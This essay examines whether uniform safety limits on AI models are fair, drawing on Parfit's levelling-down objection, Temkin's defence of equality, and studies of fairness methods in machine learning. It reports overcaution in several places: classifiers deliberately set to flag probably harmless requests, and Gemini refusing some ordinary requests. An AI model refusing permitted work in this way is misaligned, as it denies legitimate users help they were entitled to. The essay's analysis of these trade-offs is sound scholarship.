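# Fairness objections to AI safety measures that reduce capability for all users

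## Limiting a model for everyone, and the problem of levelling down

A uniform limit on an AI model is a measure that reduces what the deployed model will do for every user. Developers set such limits mostly because a few users could use the model to cause serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological attack, and sometimes because users themselves could be harmed. The limits also burden other people. A vaccine researcher, for example, loses the same help with viruses that the developer wants to keep from a terrorist.

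Some people object that limiting a model for everyone is unfair to users who have done nothing wrong, because it restricts them on account of those who misuse it. Others object more to the alternative, in which a developer gives selected users the full model and the public a weaker one. A uniform limit avoids that inequality, but it may do so by making the selected users worse off without making anyone else better off. Philosophers call this levelling down, and they disagree about whether the resulting equality has any value.

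### Four ways to limit a model

The earliest point at which a developer can limit a model is in training. Removing virology papers from the training text, for example, produces a model that knows little virology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The strictest filter discarded any document containing two or more terms from a blocklist of words common in biothreat-related papers, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. The filtered models knew much less about dangerous biology, and the team saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects. The models still resisted relearning the material after further training on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over 10,000 steps, whereas a few hundred steps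 are enough to undo most other safeguards.

Leaving dangerous material out of training affects all users, since everyone gets the same model and no prompt can elicit what it never learned. Many users have no use for virology, for example, and will not notice. But it is hard to control exactly what knowledge is removed. O'Brien and colleagues chose to filter too much rather than too little, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists filtering errors and damage to the quality of the training data among the method's difficulties. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add that where a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly by any method. Users can also supply part of the missing knowledge themselves. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still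 use dangerous information provided during a conversation, for instance through a search tool, which helps an attacker who has the right papers as much as it helps a specialist.

Removing knowledge from a model that already has it is extremely hard, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). A developer can instead avoid training the model on related tasks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, experimented with selectively reducing Claude Opus 4.7's cybersecurity skills during training. It avoided training a later model, Claude Opus 5, on cybersecurity tasks altogether, according to its *Introducing Claude Opus 5*. Opus 5 still improved at these tasks as it became more capable in general. It came close to Anthropic's stronger Mythos 5 at finding software vulnerabilities but remained far behind at turning them into attacks.

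After a model has learned from text, the developer can use examples and feedback to train it to decline certain requests. This refusal training affects only the people who make those requests. In its guidance for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and to choose the best response for the whole group. The model should decline the most dangerous tasks even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to hurt others, but it may help with tasks that can do little damage even if most senders mean ill. For example, it should probably answer a question about which household chemicals give off a dangerous gas when mixed, because most people who ask are curious or careful, but it should be more hesitant to give step-by-step instructions for making the gas. The model keeps the capability after this training, which is a weakness, and Roland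 and colleagues count refusal training among the methods that a determined user can get around.

A classifier, a smaller automated system outside the model, does similar sorting. It checks requests or answers and triggers a safeguard when it detects a restricted subject. The safeguard may be a refusal or a fallback to a less capable model, as happens with some biology questions put to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Classifiers screen every user but change the service only for those whose requests they flag.

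That group is larger than the group of people asking for something dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin", in which the company sets the classifiers to trigger on requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. The group can even include people who typed nothing suspicious, because the checks also cover files, search results and other material that the model reads, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns users. The result of a flag also varies. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that a flagged prompt got a weaker model's answer in Anthropic's own apps, but an outright refusal through the programming interface that software developers use, unless they had set up a fallback. With Opus 5, Anthropic has also begun to consider signals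 of how far it can trust an account, so this kind of screening need not treat all users exactly alike.

The bluntest method is to withdraw the model, so every user loses it for every purpose, even drafting a cover letter. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing them. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

### Two questions about fairness

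Fairness can be a reason for a limit or a complaint against one, and people often confuse the two. Whether the equality a limit brings counts in its favour is a separate question from whether the limit is unfair, meaning that it wrongs somebody. A limit justified entirely by preventing bioterrorism might still be unfair to the virologists who bear much of the burden. A person could also think that the virologists have no complaint, yet see no merit in everyone having the same restricted model.

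Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995) distinguishes comparative justice, which depends on how people fare relative to one another, from non-comparative justice, which depends only on facts about the person, such as what he or she deserves. Under comparative justice, it may be unfair to deny someone a share that others receive. Parfit observed that if we treated everyone equally unjustly, there would be no comparative injustice, but each person would still have been wronged. Similarly, a user will struggle to complain of favouritism when a limit applies to everyone. She can still say that the limit withholds something owed to her, and the fact that nobody else has it does not answer this complaint.

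Limits on only some users invite the comparative complaint that those users get less than others. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) argues that selectively restricting access to AI lacks moral justification, and it counts tiered pricing, regional restrictions and privileges for particular institutions as examples. The paper offers little support for uniform limits, however, because it asks for AI's capabilities to remain accessible to all, and uniform limits conflict with that demand too.

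### Why a uniform limit needs two reasons

A developer may have good grounds for denying a would-be attacker any help with a pathogen, but those grounds alone do not justify denying help to a vaccine researcher who would never misuse it. To defend a uniform limit, the developer needs a reason to restrict the risky users and a reason to restrict everyone else. Preventing harm usually justifies restricting the risky users, but it cannot by itself justify restricting people who would never misuse the model, because doing so prevents no misuse.

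Developers usually extend a restriction to everyone because they cannot tell users apart. The withdrawal of June 2026 is an unusually clear example. US export controls on both models obliged Anthropic to keep them from foreign nationals. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, including Americans, whom the order gave no reason to exclude.

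Looking at the request instead of the person does not always help. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and that the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic components of snake venom. Requests for help with such work are dual-use, meaning they could serve either legitimate work or serious harm, and someone with bad intentions can word a request to look like a legitimate one. The exercise of imagining 1,000 people sending the same request addresses this problem. Since the model typically cannot verify who is asking, it has to give them all the same response, and refusing one sender who would cause harm means refusing the other 999.

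Cost can also lead a developer to limit a model for everyone. The most secure way to give users different capabilities would be to train a separate model for each combination, with different text removed from the training data each time, but this is too expensive for the largest models. Roland and colleagues tested a cheaper method, in which they confined what the network learned about each sensitive subject to a separate module that could be switched on or off after training. With four such subjects, including virology and cybersecurity, a single training run could roughly replace five filtered models. The method also worked better when labels were missing. When half of the training text was unlabelled, filtered models still learned the sensitive subjects about as well as an unfiltered model does after 85% of its training, compared with 60% for the modular model.

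The largest model in these experiments had 5 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues do not know whether the results hold for frontier models. If they do, cost becomes a weaker reason to give every user the same limited model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) also notes that this family of techniques can yield one model with the dangerous capability, for trusted users, and one without it.

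A developer has less choice about whom to limit when a model's weights are open, because anyone can download and modify the model. The developer cannot check who is running a copy or recall it later. A lasting limit has to be built into the model itself, as O'Brien and colleagues intended with their filtering, so it applies to everyone who downloads the public version.

Fairness gives a different kind of reason, which Parfit described as the thought that if certain goods go to some people, they should go to all. By itself, this favours giving everyone the full model. But if the need to prevent harm has already ruled that out, the only way to treat everyone alike is to give the capability to nobody. A firm believer in equal treatment may then conclude that the vaccine researcher should go without it too. Parfit also mentioned a milder view, on which equality is the default and anyone who departs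 from it must give a moral reason. On this view, the researcher's need, together with proof that she is who she claims to be, might be reason enough.

A thought experiment can separate fairness from the other reasons for limiting a model for everyone. If identity checks were perfect, instant and free, and serving several versions of the model cost nothing, a developer who had limited everyone because it couldn't tell which users were safe, or to save money, would lift the limit for the safe users. Only a developer motivated by fairness would keep it for them.

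### Levelling down and the four policies

Levelling down means reducing inequality by making the better off worse off, with no gain to anyone. Parfit used it to object to the view that equality is good in itself. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) found levelling down in software designed to treat demographic groups equally. If a cancer-screening system detects a larger share of cancers in one group of patients than in another, its designers can narrow the gap by improving detection for the worse-served group or by letting the system miss more cancers in the better-served group. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to the second remedy when the loss to one group does nothing to help the other.

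What matters for AI limits, too, is whether users' loss protects someone else. If it does, the limit is a trade between people, and its terms can be debated. Otherwise, the limit achieves nothing except a smaller gap between people.

The table illustrates the difference with a simple example, giving the welfare of three equal-sized groups under four policies. Specialists, such as virologists and security researchers, need the dual-use capabilities for their work. Ordinary users benefit somewhat from them. Outsiders do not use the model but can be harmed by those who do.

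| Policy | Specialists | Ordinary users | Outsiders | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full capability for all | 100 | 75 | 36 | 211 |
| B: verified access | 95 | 60 | 55 | 210 |
| C: a uniform limit that works | 60 | 60 | 60 | 180 |
| D: a uniform limit that stops no misuse | 60 | 60 | 36 | 156 |

These numbers are invented for illustration and are not evidence about the effects of any real limit. They follow Parfit's convention for his own invented figures, that each extra unit is a roughly equal benefit, however well off the person who receives it. Going from 36 to 37 benefits an outsider about as much as going from 99 to 100 benefits a specialist. The sums in the last column are meaningful only under this assumption.

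Under policy A, outsiders are at 36 because misuse harms them. Policy B gives checked users capabilities that the developer withholds from the public. Anthropic does something similar with *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which vetted organisations can use while everyone else gets the same underlying model with tighter safeguards. In the example, specialists lose 5 points because the checks are inconvenient, and outsiders rise only to 55 because a little misuse still gets through. Policies C and D impose the same limit on the same users. The limit stops the misuse under C, but under D the misusers find other means and outsiders are no safer than before.

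Moving from A to D is levelling down. Specialists lose 40 points and ordinary users lose 15, outsiders stay at 36, and the gap between the best-off and worst-off groups shrinks from 64 points to 24. Moving from A to C is not levelling down, because outsiders gain 24 points. This alone doesn't justify C, because its users lose 55 points in total to produce that gain, and anyone who defends C on these figures has to explain why the outsiders' gain should outweigh the users' larger loss.

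C and D look identical to users. Nobody could tell them apart by reading the rule or asking the developer what it was for, since the aim in both cases may have been to protect the public. The software designers whom Mittelstadt and colleagues criticise were trying to produce equality, whereas a developer who ends up with D was probably trying to produce safety and failed. D is still levelling down, because the definition depends only on who gained and who lost, not on motive.

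Whether policy C levels down also depends on the policy it is compared with. Relative to B, C takes 35 points from specialists, leaves ordinary users where they were and gives outsiders 5. Outsiders gain only because the checks under B let some misuse through. If the checks were perfect, outsiders would have 60 points under B too, and moving from B to C would be levelling down, even though the limit in C works exactly as its designers hoped. Fairness would then be the only reason to extend the limit to specialists, and nobody would gain from the extension unless equality is itself good for people.

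## The case against: equality bought by making everyone worse off

Parfit thought that equality is not in itself good for people. Being worse off than others can make someone envious or put her in their power, but these are effects of inequality. To set them aside, he imagined being worse off than people he had never heard of, who had no influence on his life. It would be better for him to have as much as they did, but he would gain nothing if they lost what they had.

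Some egalitarians accept this and still believe that equality makes the world better. They could see some value in keeping a dual-use capability from specialists even if it made nobody safer. The levelling-down objection is an argument that they are mistaken.

### The argument step by step

The objection applies to telic egalitarianism, the view that it is bad in itself, apart from any effects, if some people are worse off than others. In one of Parfit's examples, an ocean that nobody has yet crossed divides the world's population. People on one side have a well-being level of 100, and people on the other have a level of 200. Neither side knows that the other exists, so the inequality causes no envy, conflict or domination, but a telic egalitarian still counts it as bad.

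Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. It is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others.
2. If something is bad in itself, its disappearance is in one way a change for the better, however it comes about.
3. A natural disaster could remove inequality by destroying everything extra that the better off have, without helping anyone else.
4. So this disaster would be in one way a change for the better.
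5. But it would not be a change for the better in any way.
6. So it is not in itself bad if some people are worse off than others.

A telic egalitarian will find it hard to deny that it is an improvement when something bad disappears. If inequality is bad whatever caused it, it seems arbitrary to welcome its end only when the right sort of event ends it. Most of the dispute is therefore about whether the disaster was good in any respect.

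Parfit argued that if it is bad that some people can see and others cannot, then blinding the sighted would be in one way better, even though it would do nothing for the blind. In *Equality and Priority*, a shortened version of the lecture, Parfit (1997) wrote that such implications could plausibly be regarded as monstrous or absurd. An egalitarian might answer that only inequality in resources is bad, so the eyesight example doesn't apply. But the natural disaster destroys only resources, and it seems almost as hard to welcome.

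Derek Parfit did not object to redistribution as such. He imagined a world in which every birth produces twins, one sighted and one blind, and surgeons transplant one eye from the sighted twin to the other. He was inclined to think this policy justified because the blind twin would gain so much. If the surgeons instead threw the eye away, the twins would be a little closer to equal, but a believer in the levelling-down objection would say that the operation had achieved nothing.

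Many people would defend this verdict with the person-affecting claim that nothing can be better or worse in any respect unless it is better or worse for someone. Parfit did not, because he found this claim less plausible than the objection itself and thought it could not strengthen the objection. He concluded that the objection has great force but is not decisive.

### Which egalitarians it threatens

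Nearly all egalitarians agree that levelling down would usually be wrong, because they also care about how well off people are, so that claim is not the objection itself. Parfit called these egalitarians pluralists. Someone who cared about equality alone would prefer a world with everyone at a welfare level of 150 to one with half the people at 199 and half at 200. A pluralist would usually accept the one-point gap for the extra welfare.

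The argument can therefore aim at two different conclusions. The first is that levelling down never makes an outcome better overall. This is enough to challenge those whom Parfit called Strong Egalitarians, who think inequality is so bad that it can make an outcome worse even when nobody in it is worse off. The second is that levelling down does not make an outcome better in any respect. A critic has to show this to refute Moderates, who already agree that the loss outweighs the gain in equality and claim only that something about the result is good.

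On the Moderate view, equality still affects choices whenever one person's gain means a loss for another. Parfit used three outcomes to defend the view against the worry that it makes equality matter only when nothing has to be given up for it. A Moderate prefers half the people at 100 and half at 200 to everyone at 100, because all of the inequality comes from benefits to some people. When nobody loses, a large inequality requires large benefits, so the good and the bad grow roughly in step. But she can judge half at 70 and half at 200 to be worse than everyone at 100, even though the better off gain more than three times what the worse off lose.

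In the earlier table, policy A gives all users full capability, while policy D limits everyone equally but stops no misuse. All telic egalitarians must grant that D is better in one way, because it leaves a smaller gap. A Moderate would still choose A, and so would give a developer the same advice as someone who accepts the objection. Only a Strong Egalitarian might recommend D.

She would then have to explain why the levelling should stop there, because outsiders are still behind, at 36 points to the users' 60. Everyone would be equal if the developer could bring users down to 36 too. She could answer that going from A to D reduces welfare by 55 points and narrows the gap by 40, while going on to 36 for everyone reduces welfare by another 48 and narrows the gap by only 24. Someone who thought each point of equality worth about one and a half points of welfare would stop at D. But her defence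 of the limit now depends on how much welfare a point of equality is worth, and Parfit admitted that pluralists have no principled way to decide that.

A narrower version of the case for D ignores outsiders and compares only users, who are all customers of the same developer. The limit then leaves all users equal, at 60 each. But this example is harsher than the usual one, because even the worse-off users lose 15 points.

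### Equality as a duty

Deontic egalitarianism is less exposed to the objection. On this view, inequality is objectionable when it comes from unjust treatment, and people sometimes ought to treat others equally, but equality does not make an outcome better. A deontic egalitarian can therefore deny that the natural disaster is good in any way. Parfit mentioned two forms the view could take. On the first, we have a reason to remove inequality only when, and only because, doing so benefits the worse off. On the second, people who are worse off through no fault or choice of their own have a claim to be raised to the level of others, but no claim to have others lowered to theirs. An ordinary user who holds either view can ask the developer to give her the specialist's model, but not to take it away from the specialist.

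This protection also limits which inequalities deontic egalitarians can object to. They cannot object to the inequality between two peoples who have never met, or to the unequal talents people are born with, since no one has treated anyone unjustly. This limit matters less for AI models, because a developer decides who gets which version. But some deontic views apply only among people who cooperate to produce a good, or who belong to the same community. Someone who holds such a view could condemn a gap between two groups of users while ignoring outsiders, who are the worst off in the example.

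Some views about justice are also open to this objection. Parfit quoted the philosopher Christopher Ake, who held that justice is complete equality of benefits and burdens. Ake accepted that it would, strictly speaking, be just to impose a burden on someone who had come into good fortune, though he thought other considerations would override this. A developer who believed that a capability must go to everyone or to no one would be in a similar position. He would not have to say that the world is better when the vaccine researcher goes without it, but he would still be withholding it from her for the sake of people who gain nothing.

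### Priority instead of equality

Parfit's alternative was the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Here "worse off" means worse off than the recipient might have been, not worse off than other people. Parfit compared the worse off to people high on a mountain, who find it hard to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down.

The priority view often supports the same policies as egalitarianism. In the divided world, moving everyone to 140 would lower each person in the better-off half by 60 points and raise each person in the worse-off half by 40. A utilitarian, who counts all benefits equally, would oppose this. On the priority view, the change would be an improvement if gains to the worse off counted for more than one and a half times as much as losses to the better off. Parfit left these weights to judgement, so the priority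 view is no more precise than pluralist egalitarianism in this respect.

The two views disagree when nobody gains. A specialist's loss matters less than an equal loss to an outsider, but it is still a loss, and a narrower gap does not make up for it. Policy D is therefore worse than A. But Policy C, the uniform limit that works, benefits outsiders, and benefits to them carry extra weight.

Parfit suspected that many people who speak of equality really care about giving priority to the worse off. The philosopher Richard Norman had written that everybody should, as far as possible, have an equally worthwhile life. Making some lives less worthwhile would serve that aim just as well as improving others. Parfit thought the position would be stronger without the word "equally". Removing the word "equal" is also a useful test for complaints about AI. Someone who demands equal access to a powerful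 model may really want access, and a rule that denies the model to everybody will not satisfy her.

The priority view cannot support every fairness complaint. Suppose a developer gives its friends a better model without making anyone worse off. On the priority view this is an improvement, since some people benefit and no one loses. Anyone who still finds it unfair cares about how people compare, and has a reason to look for a form of egalitarianism that avoids the levelling-down objection.

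### Valuing equality only when someone gains

Philosophers including Andrew Mason, Nils Holtug and Campbell Brown have debated whether a conditional view of equality would solve the problem. On this view, equality is good in itself, but only when somebody benefits from the move towards it. Blinding the sighted would then have no merit, because it helps nobody. Transplanting an eye to a blind twin would be good partly because it made the twins more equal.

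The condition makes the value of equality jump abruptly. Under policy D, outsiders stay at 36, so the narrower gap does not count in the limit's favour. If the limit stopped one minor attack and raised outsiders to 37, the condition would hold, and the whole reduction in the gap from 64 points to 23 would count. It is hard to believe that one point could make so much difference. A defender could reply that the value of equality should grow with the size of the gain. That removes the jump but makes the view much more like the priority view, since how it ranks policies would then depend mostly on benefits to the worse off.

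A deeper difficulty appears with three outcomes. The figures are invented.

| Outcome | First person | Second person | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Y | 40 | 55 | 15 |
| Z | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Moving from X to Y narrows the gap and benefits the second person, so Y is better than X as far as equality goes. Moving from Y to Z narrows the gap again and benefits the first person, so Z is better than Y. Yet moving directly from X to Z benefits nobody, so Z is not better than X. If "better" works as it normally does, Z must be better than X, and the condition does not rule out levelling down.

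A conditional egalitarian could accept that comparisons of equality are peculiar in this way. She could also say that she was only describing when people have a reason to equalise, not ranking outcomes. This second reply is easier to defend because reasons can depend on the available alternatives, but it amounts to adopting the deontic view. Conditional egalitarianism looks unstable as an account of what makes the world better. It remains defensible as a rule of conduct, but that rule gives a developer no reason to impose D.

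Larry Temkin, by contrast, accepts that a world where everyone is blind is in one respect better than a world where only some people are.

### How software levels down

Designers of machine-learning systems have levelled down in practice, usually without meaning to. Common measures of fairness compare a system's results for different groups. One of them, equal opportunity, requires the system to detect the same share of true cases in each group. For a cancer detector and two groups of patients, this means:

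P(flagged | cancer, group 1) = P(flagged | cancer, group 2)

The equation does not specify how many cancers a detector should find, so a detector that never flags anyone satisfies it by finding none in either group.

Mittelstadt and colleagues call the result "strict egalitarianism by default" because merely choosing such a measure commits designers to equality, no matter how much worse off it makes people. In their cancer-screening example, suppose the system finds 90 of every 100 cancers in one group and 70 in the other (the figures are again invented). Missing 20 more in the first group would satisfy the measure just as well as finding 20 more in the second.

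The Oxford Internet Institute's *Unfair Fairness* website, made by the same research team, explains how designers can end up making people worse off for the sake of equality. Its example is a system that wrongly rates too many Black defendants as likely to reoffend, which can keep them in jail before trial. The designers can start by changing the least certain "high risk" ratings to "low risk". Each change narrows the gap between Black and white defendants, but eventually too many of the new ratings are wrong. If a gap remains, the only way to close it is to rate some low-risk white defendants as high risk. Some of them are then jailed before trial, without any Black defendant being better off.

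Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that levelling down harms relations between people as well as their material position. They name stigma, loss of solidarity, unequal concern and missed opportunities for substantive equality, which means improving the real situation of disadvantaged people. A hospital that weakened everyone's screening because of one group's poor results might make other patients resent that group, and it would still miss the same cancers as before. These reasons apply even for someone who rejects Parfit's objection, because they concern the effects of levelling down rather than the value of equality.

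Their alternative is a minimum rate constraint, a floor that the system must reach for every group. With a floor of 85 cancers in every 100, the designers would have to find 15 more in the worse-served group and could leave the other group at 90. A gap of 5 would remain, but equalizing the groups at 70 would break the rule. Someone has to choose the level of the floor, and a system that catches more cancers usually raises more false alarms too.

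Applying the same idea to the four policies shows how much that choice matters. A floor of 55 points of welfare for every group rules out A and D, which both leave outsiders at 36. It allows verified access (policy B, at 95, 60 and 55) and the uniform limit that works (C, at 60 for each group). A floor of 60 allows only C. A floor can therefore support a uniform limit, but only if the limit protects somebody.

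### Evidence from image recognition and since

*Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) provided the clearest early evidence. It tested a range of fairness methods on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. There, the existing methods lowered accuracy for both men and women, and the gap narrowed because the better-served group lost more. Researchers had assumed that these methods gave up some accuracy for the best-served group to improve it for the worst-served.

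Large neural networks can fit their training images almost perfectly. They make almost no errors on those images for either group, so a rule that equalises errors there has almost nothing to correct. The differences between groups appear on new images, and Zietlow and colleagues point out that a method can always narrow them by making the network worse in general. Simpler models make many mistakes even in training, so a rule can shift errors from one group to another.

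Their own method created extra training images for whichever group the network served worst. With four groups and 160,000 images, accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. In a smaller test with two groups, accuracy for the worse-served group rose slightly, from 85.7% to 85.9%, but the gap in equal opportunity grew from 23.2 to 25.0. Anyone judging by the gap alone would have rejected the method, even though it helped the worse-served group.

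Later work has narrowed the finding. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods on 44 tasks using tabular data, such as predicting income or credit risk. They found that disadvantaged groups gained at the expense of privileged groups, rather than levelling down. Disadvantaged groups received favourable decisions much more often in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks, and privileged groups received them much less often in 31.3% to 62.5%. This fits the 2022 explanation, since models usually make plenty of errors on such data that can be redistributed. When Chen and colleagues applied the best method only to the disadvantaged groups, those groups gained and the privileged groups kept what they had. Compared with applying the method to everyone, this raised the share of people receiving favourable decisions by only 0.01 on average. Even that increase may be too large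 if the number of loans or jobs is fixed.

In image recognition, the problem has persisted, but designers can often avoid it. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared methods on seven image datasets under a "no-harm" condition, under which no group may do worse than it would with an ordinary, well-tuned model. Most of the specialised fairness methods did not clearly beat that model when accuracy counted as well as fairness. Training on varied copies of the images often improved both, which supports the 2022 advice to improve what the network learns about everyone. *FairSelect* (2026) also reports that only a minority of single methods improved fairness, though some combinations did so with no loss of performance.

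These results suggest that levelling down is more a fault of particular methods than a necessary consequence of fairness. It can still be hard to spot. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) warns that an audit may record a genuine fairness gain while the model gets worse for everyone. Some of this is chance, since pairs of ordinary models that differed only in their random starting point showed the same pattern 55% of the time. Almost all of the excess over that rate came from one method, which adjusts the score a person needs for a favourable decision. It lowered performance by a similar amount in every group.

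### Products that levelled down

In a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice over discriminatory advertising, Meta, which owns Facebook, agreed to make the audience for each housing advert closer in sex and estimated race to the mix of people eligible to see it. Its system does this by raising or lowering the advertiser's bids for particular users. For *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Imana, Shen and colleagues bought 36 pairs of identical adverts and ran one of each pair with the system switched on.

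The system did what the settlement required. In all 18 comparisons by race, it brought the audience from more than 10% away from the target to less than 10% away. But the adverts reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and advertisers paid 12% more for each person reached. The team looked more closely at an advert for a hair product, which they expected to reach mostly Black women without the system. In four of six comparisons, the system reduced the number of people reached in both groups being compared, whether Black and white users or women and men.

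Each test advert had a budget of only $20 and ran for a day, and the two adverts in a pair went to separate audiences, so competition from other advertisers may have affected the results. The average loss still matters, because Imana and colleagues also found a way to avoid much of it. Dividing an advert's budget between groups reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, and at a lower cost. Simulations in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggest another remedy. When a rule also required the platform to show an advert as many times in total as before, at least one group gained, and the platform bore the loss instead of its users.

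Google has gone further and withdrawn features. In 2015, its Photos app labelled pictures of two Black people as gorillas. Google apologised and removed the label for everyone, and when The New York Times tested the app in 2023, it still could not find gorillas. The removal spared Black users a gross insult, so it was not pure levelling down, and everyone else lost little. Google is easier to criticise for leaving the label out for so long than for removing it, since a more accurate classifier would have prevented the insult while keeping the label.

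The second withdrawal affected many more uses. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people, about three weeks after introducing the feature. Google had tuned it to show a range of people, but it did so even where this made no sense, such as by depicting Nazi-era German soldiers as people of colour. It also refused some ordinary requests. The pause prevented more such pictures, but it took the feature from people whose requests had caused no trouble. Google began restoring it in August 2024, starting with paying subscribers. A telic egalitarian would have to say that even this made things worse in one way, because some users now had the feature and others did not.

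## The case that fairness counts even when no one gains

Some egalitarians accept verdicts like this one. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin defends his view that blindness for everyone would be in one respect an improvement, because it would be fairer. He thinks the levelling-down objection gives no sound reason to deny this. Equality is only one of the things he cares about, so he doesn't conclude that anyone should blind the sighted.

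### Equality as comparative fairness

In *Egalitarianism Defended*, Temkin (2003) treats concern for equality as the part of concern for fairness that deals with how people fare relative to one another. He therefore doesn't object to every inequality. He thinks it is typically unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own, but not for a criminal who could have lived honestly to be worse off than his law-abiding neighbours.

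Temkin (2014), in *Illuminating Egalitarianism*, later decided that the words about fault and choice were only a rough guide. In his view, fairness depends on whether equally deserving people fare equally well. Someone who injures herself saving a drowning child chose to help, yet it may still be unfair that she ends up worse off than others. A criminal who has evaded capture does not choose to be injured by a falling branch, but it is not unfair if he then fares worse than honest people.

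On this view, some gaps between users of an AI model may not be unfair, such as the gap between a virologist who gets a stronger model because of her training and an ordinary user who freely chose another career. It is much harder to say this about the gap between either of them and an outsider who dies in an engineered epidemic.

One of Temkin's examples involves rare berries that make people immortal. A few people happen to find and eat them, and everyone else dies as before. A child asks why she has to die when Katie, who ate the berries, doesn't. The berries harm nobody, but Temkin thinks the child is right that this is unfair, and that it would be unfair even if she had never heard of Katie. He stops short of saying that it would be better if nobody had found the berries.

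He takes a stronger position on luxuries. In a world where millions of children die from preventable causes, he would rather some bottles of fine wine went to nobody than to rich people, even if the money could not go to the children instead. He is inclined to think this is better all things considered, though his argument requires only that it be better in one respect. Presumably he treats the berries differently because people would lose more by going without them. A capability that helps cure diseases is more like the berries in this respect.

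### Saints, sinners and the person-affecting claim

Temkin traces much of the objection's force to the person-affecting claim, which he calls the Slogan. If the claim is true, blinding the sighted does not make the outcome better in any way, because it is better for nobody.

His first counterexample comes from Parfit. One generation can have children now and use up natural resources, or wait a few years and conserve them. If they wait, they will have different children, who will live better lives than the children they would have now. The children they have now cannot complain that waiting would have been better for them, because they would never have been born. The parents gain by not waiting, so nobody is worse off, yet most people think using up the resources is the worse choice.

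A defender can widen the claim to cover this case by comparing how well people fare in each outcome, whoever they are. Temkin accepts that this works for future generations but denies that it works for proportional justice, the ideal that people should fare well in proportion to how morally they have lived.

Temkin describes two afterlives using a diagram, so the figures here are invented. In the first, saints have a welfare level of 80 and sinners have 20, which is what each group deserves. In the second, saints still have 80 but sinners have 90. The second afterlife is better for the sinners and worse for nobody, so both versions of the claim imply that it is in no way worse than the first. Most people would find this hard to accept if the sinners were mass murderers.

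Someone who shares this reaction could give up proportional justice, or exempt desert from the claim. But an egalitarian can then ask to exempt equality too. They could also keep the claim by insisting that injustice is always bad for its victims, whether or not they notice. An egalitarian can say the same about inequality, in which case levelling down does benefit someone. Temkin prefers to reject the claim. He regards proportional justice as an impersonal ideal, one that can make an outcome better without making it better for anyone, and he thinks equality is another.

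The philosopher John Broome defends the view that injustice harms its victims. On this view, the saints deserve to do better than the sinners, so doing worse is an injustice that is bad for them. Temkin finds this unconvincing, because the saints might live in a separate heaven and know nothing about the sinners, or be sincerely happy for them. He also changes the example so that the saints gain enough to make up for any harm the injustice does to them. The second afterlife is then better for the sinners and no worse for the saints, even counting that harm. Temkin still thinks it is the worse of the two, because the sinners fare better than the saints.

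Parfit proposed a further variation in which there are no saints, and the sinners fare better than even saints would deserve to. If this is unjust, it is hard to say whom the injustice is bad for. Broome replied that it isn't unjust, because desert determines only how well people should fare relative to one another. Temkin thinks desert also has an absolute side, since a punishment can be too harsh for the crime whatever anyone else receives.

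These examples make a good case against the person-affecting claim, but a weaker one against the levelling-down objection. Parfit did not rest the objection on that claim, so he could give up the claim and still find it absurd to see anything good in mass blindness. Temkin answers that an insistent denial is not an argument. But his own case for equality also rests on intuition. He holds that it is unfair that some people are born blind and others are not, and that unfairness is bad. Someone can consistently find the ideal of desert appealing and see no merit in universal blindness, since each ideal needs its own support.

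But she might have to defend desert against a similar objection. Lang suggests in *Levelling down revisited* that levelling down could bring an actual distribution closer to what almost any theory of distribution prescribes. Making the sinners worse off brings them closer to what they deserve but helps nobody. If the fact that nobody benefits is enough to refute equality, it should refute proportional justice too.

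### Whether the priority view escapes

Many people who give up equality because of the objection move to the priority view. Ingmar Persson has argued that this helps them less than they think. As Temkin presents the argument, it starts from the idea that makes the person-affecting claim attractive, that a change improves things only to the extent that it benefits people. If so, two changes that benefit people equally are equally good. But on the priority view, a gain of ten points for an outsider at 36 is a bigger improvement than the same gain for a specialist at 100, although the benefit is equal, so the additional value is not an additional benefit to anyone.

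Temkin concedes that, strictly speaking, the priority view avoids the leveling-down objection, since it never counts a change as an improvement when nobody gains. But prioritarians have to accept a value that goes beyond what is good for people, so they cannot reject equality just because it does too.

Persson also had a more direct argument, which *Prioritarianism* (2014) quotes. Levelling down removes the benefits that matter least, so the average moral value of the rest goes up. Suppose a person's first unit of welfare has a moral value of 10 and the second has a value of 6. If one person has two units and another has one, the three units are worth 26, or about 8.7 each. Taking the second unit from the better-off person raises the average to 10 but reduces the total to 20.

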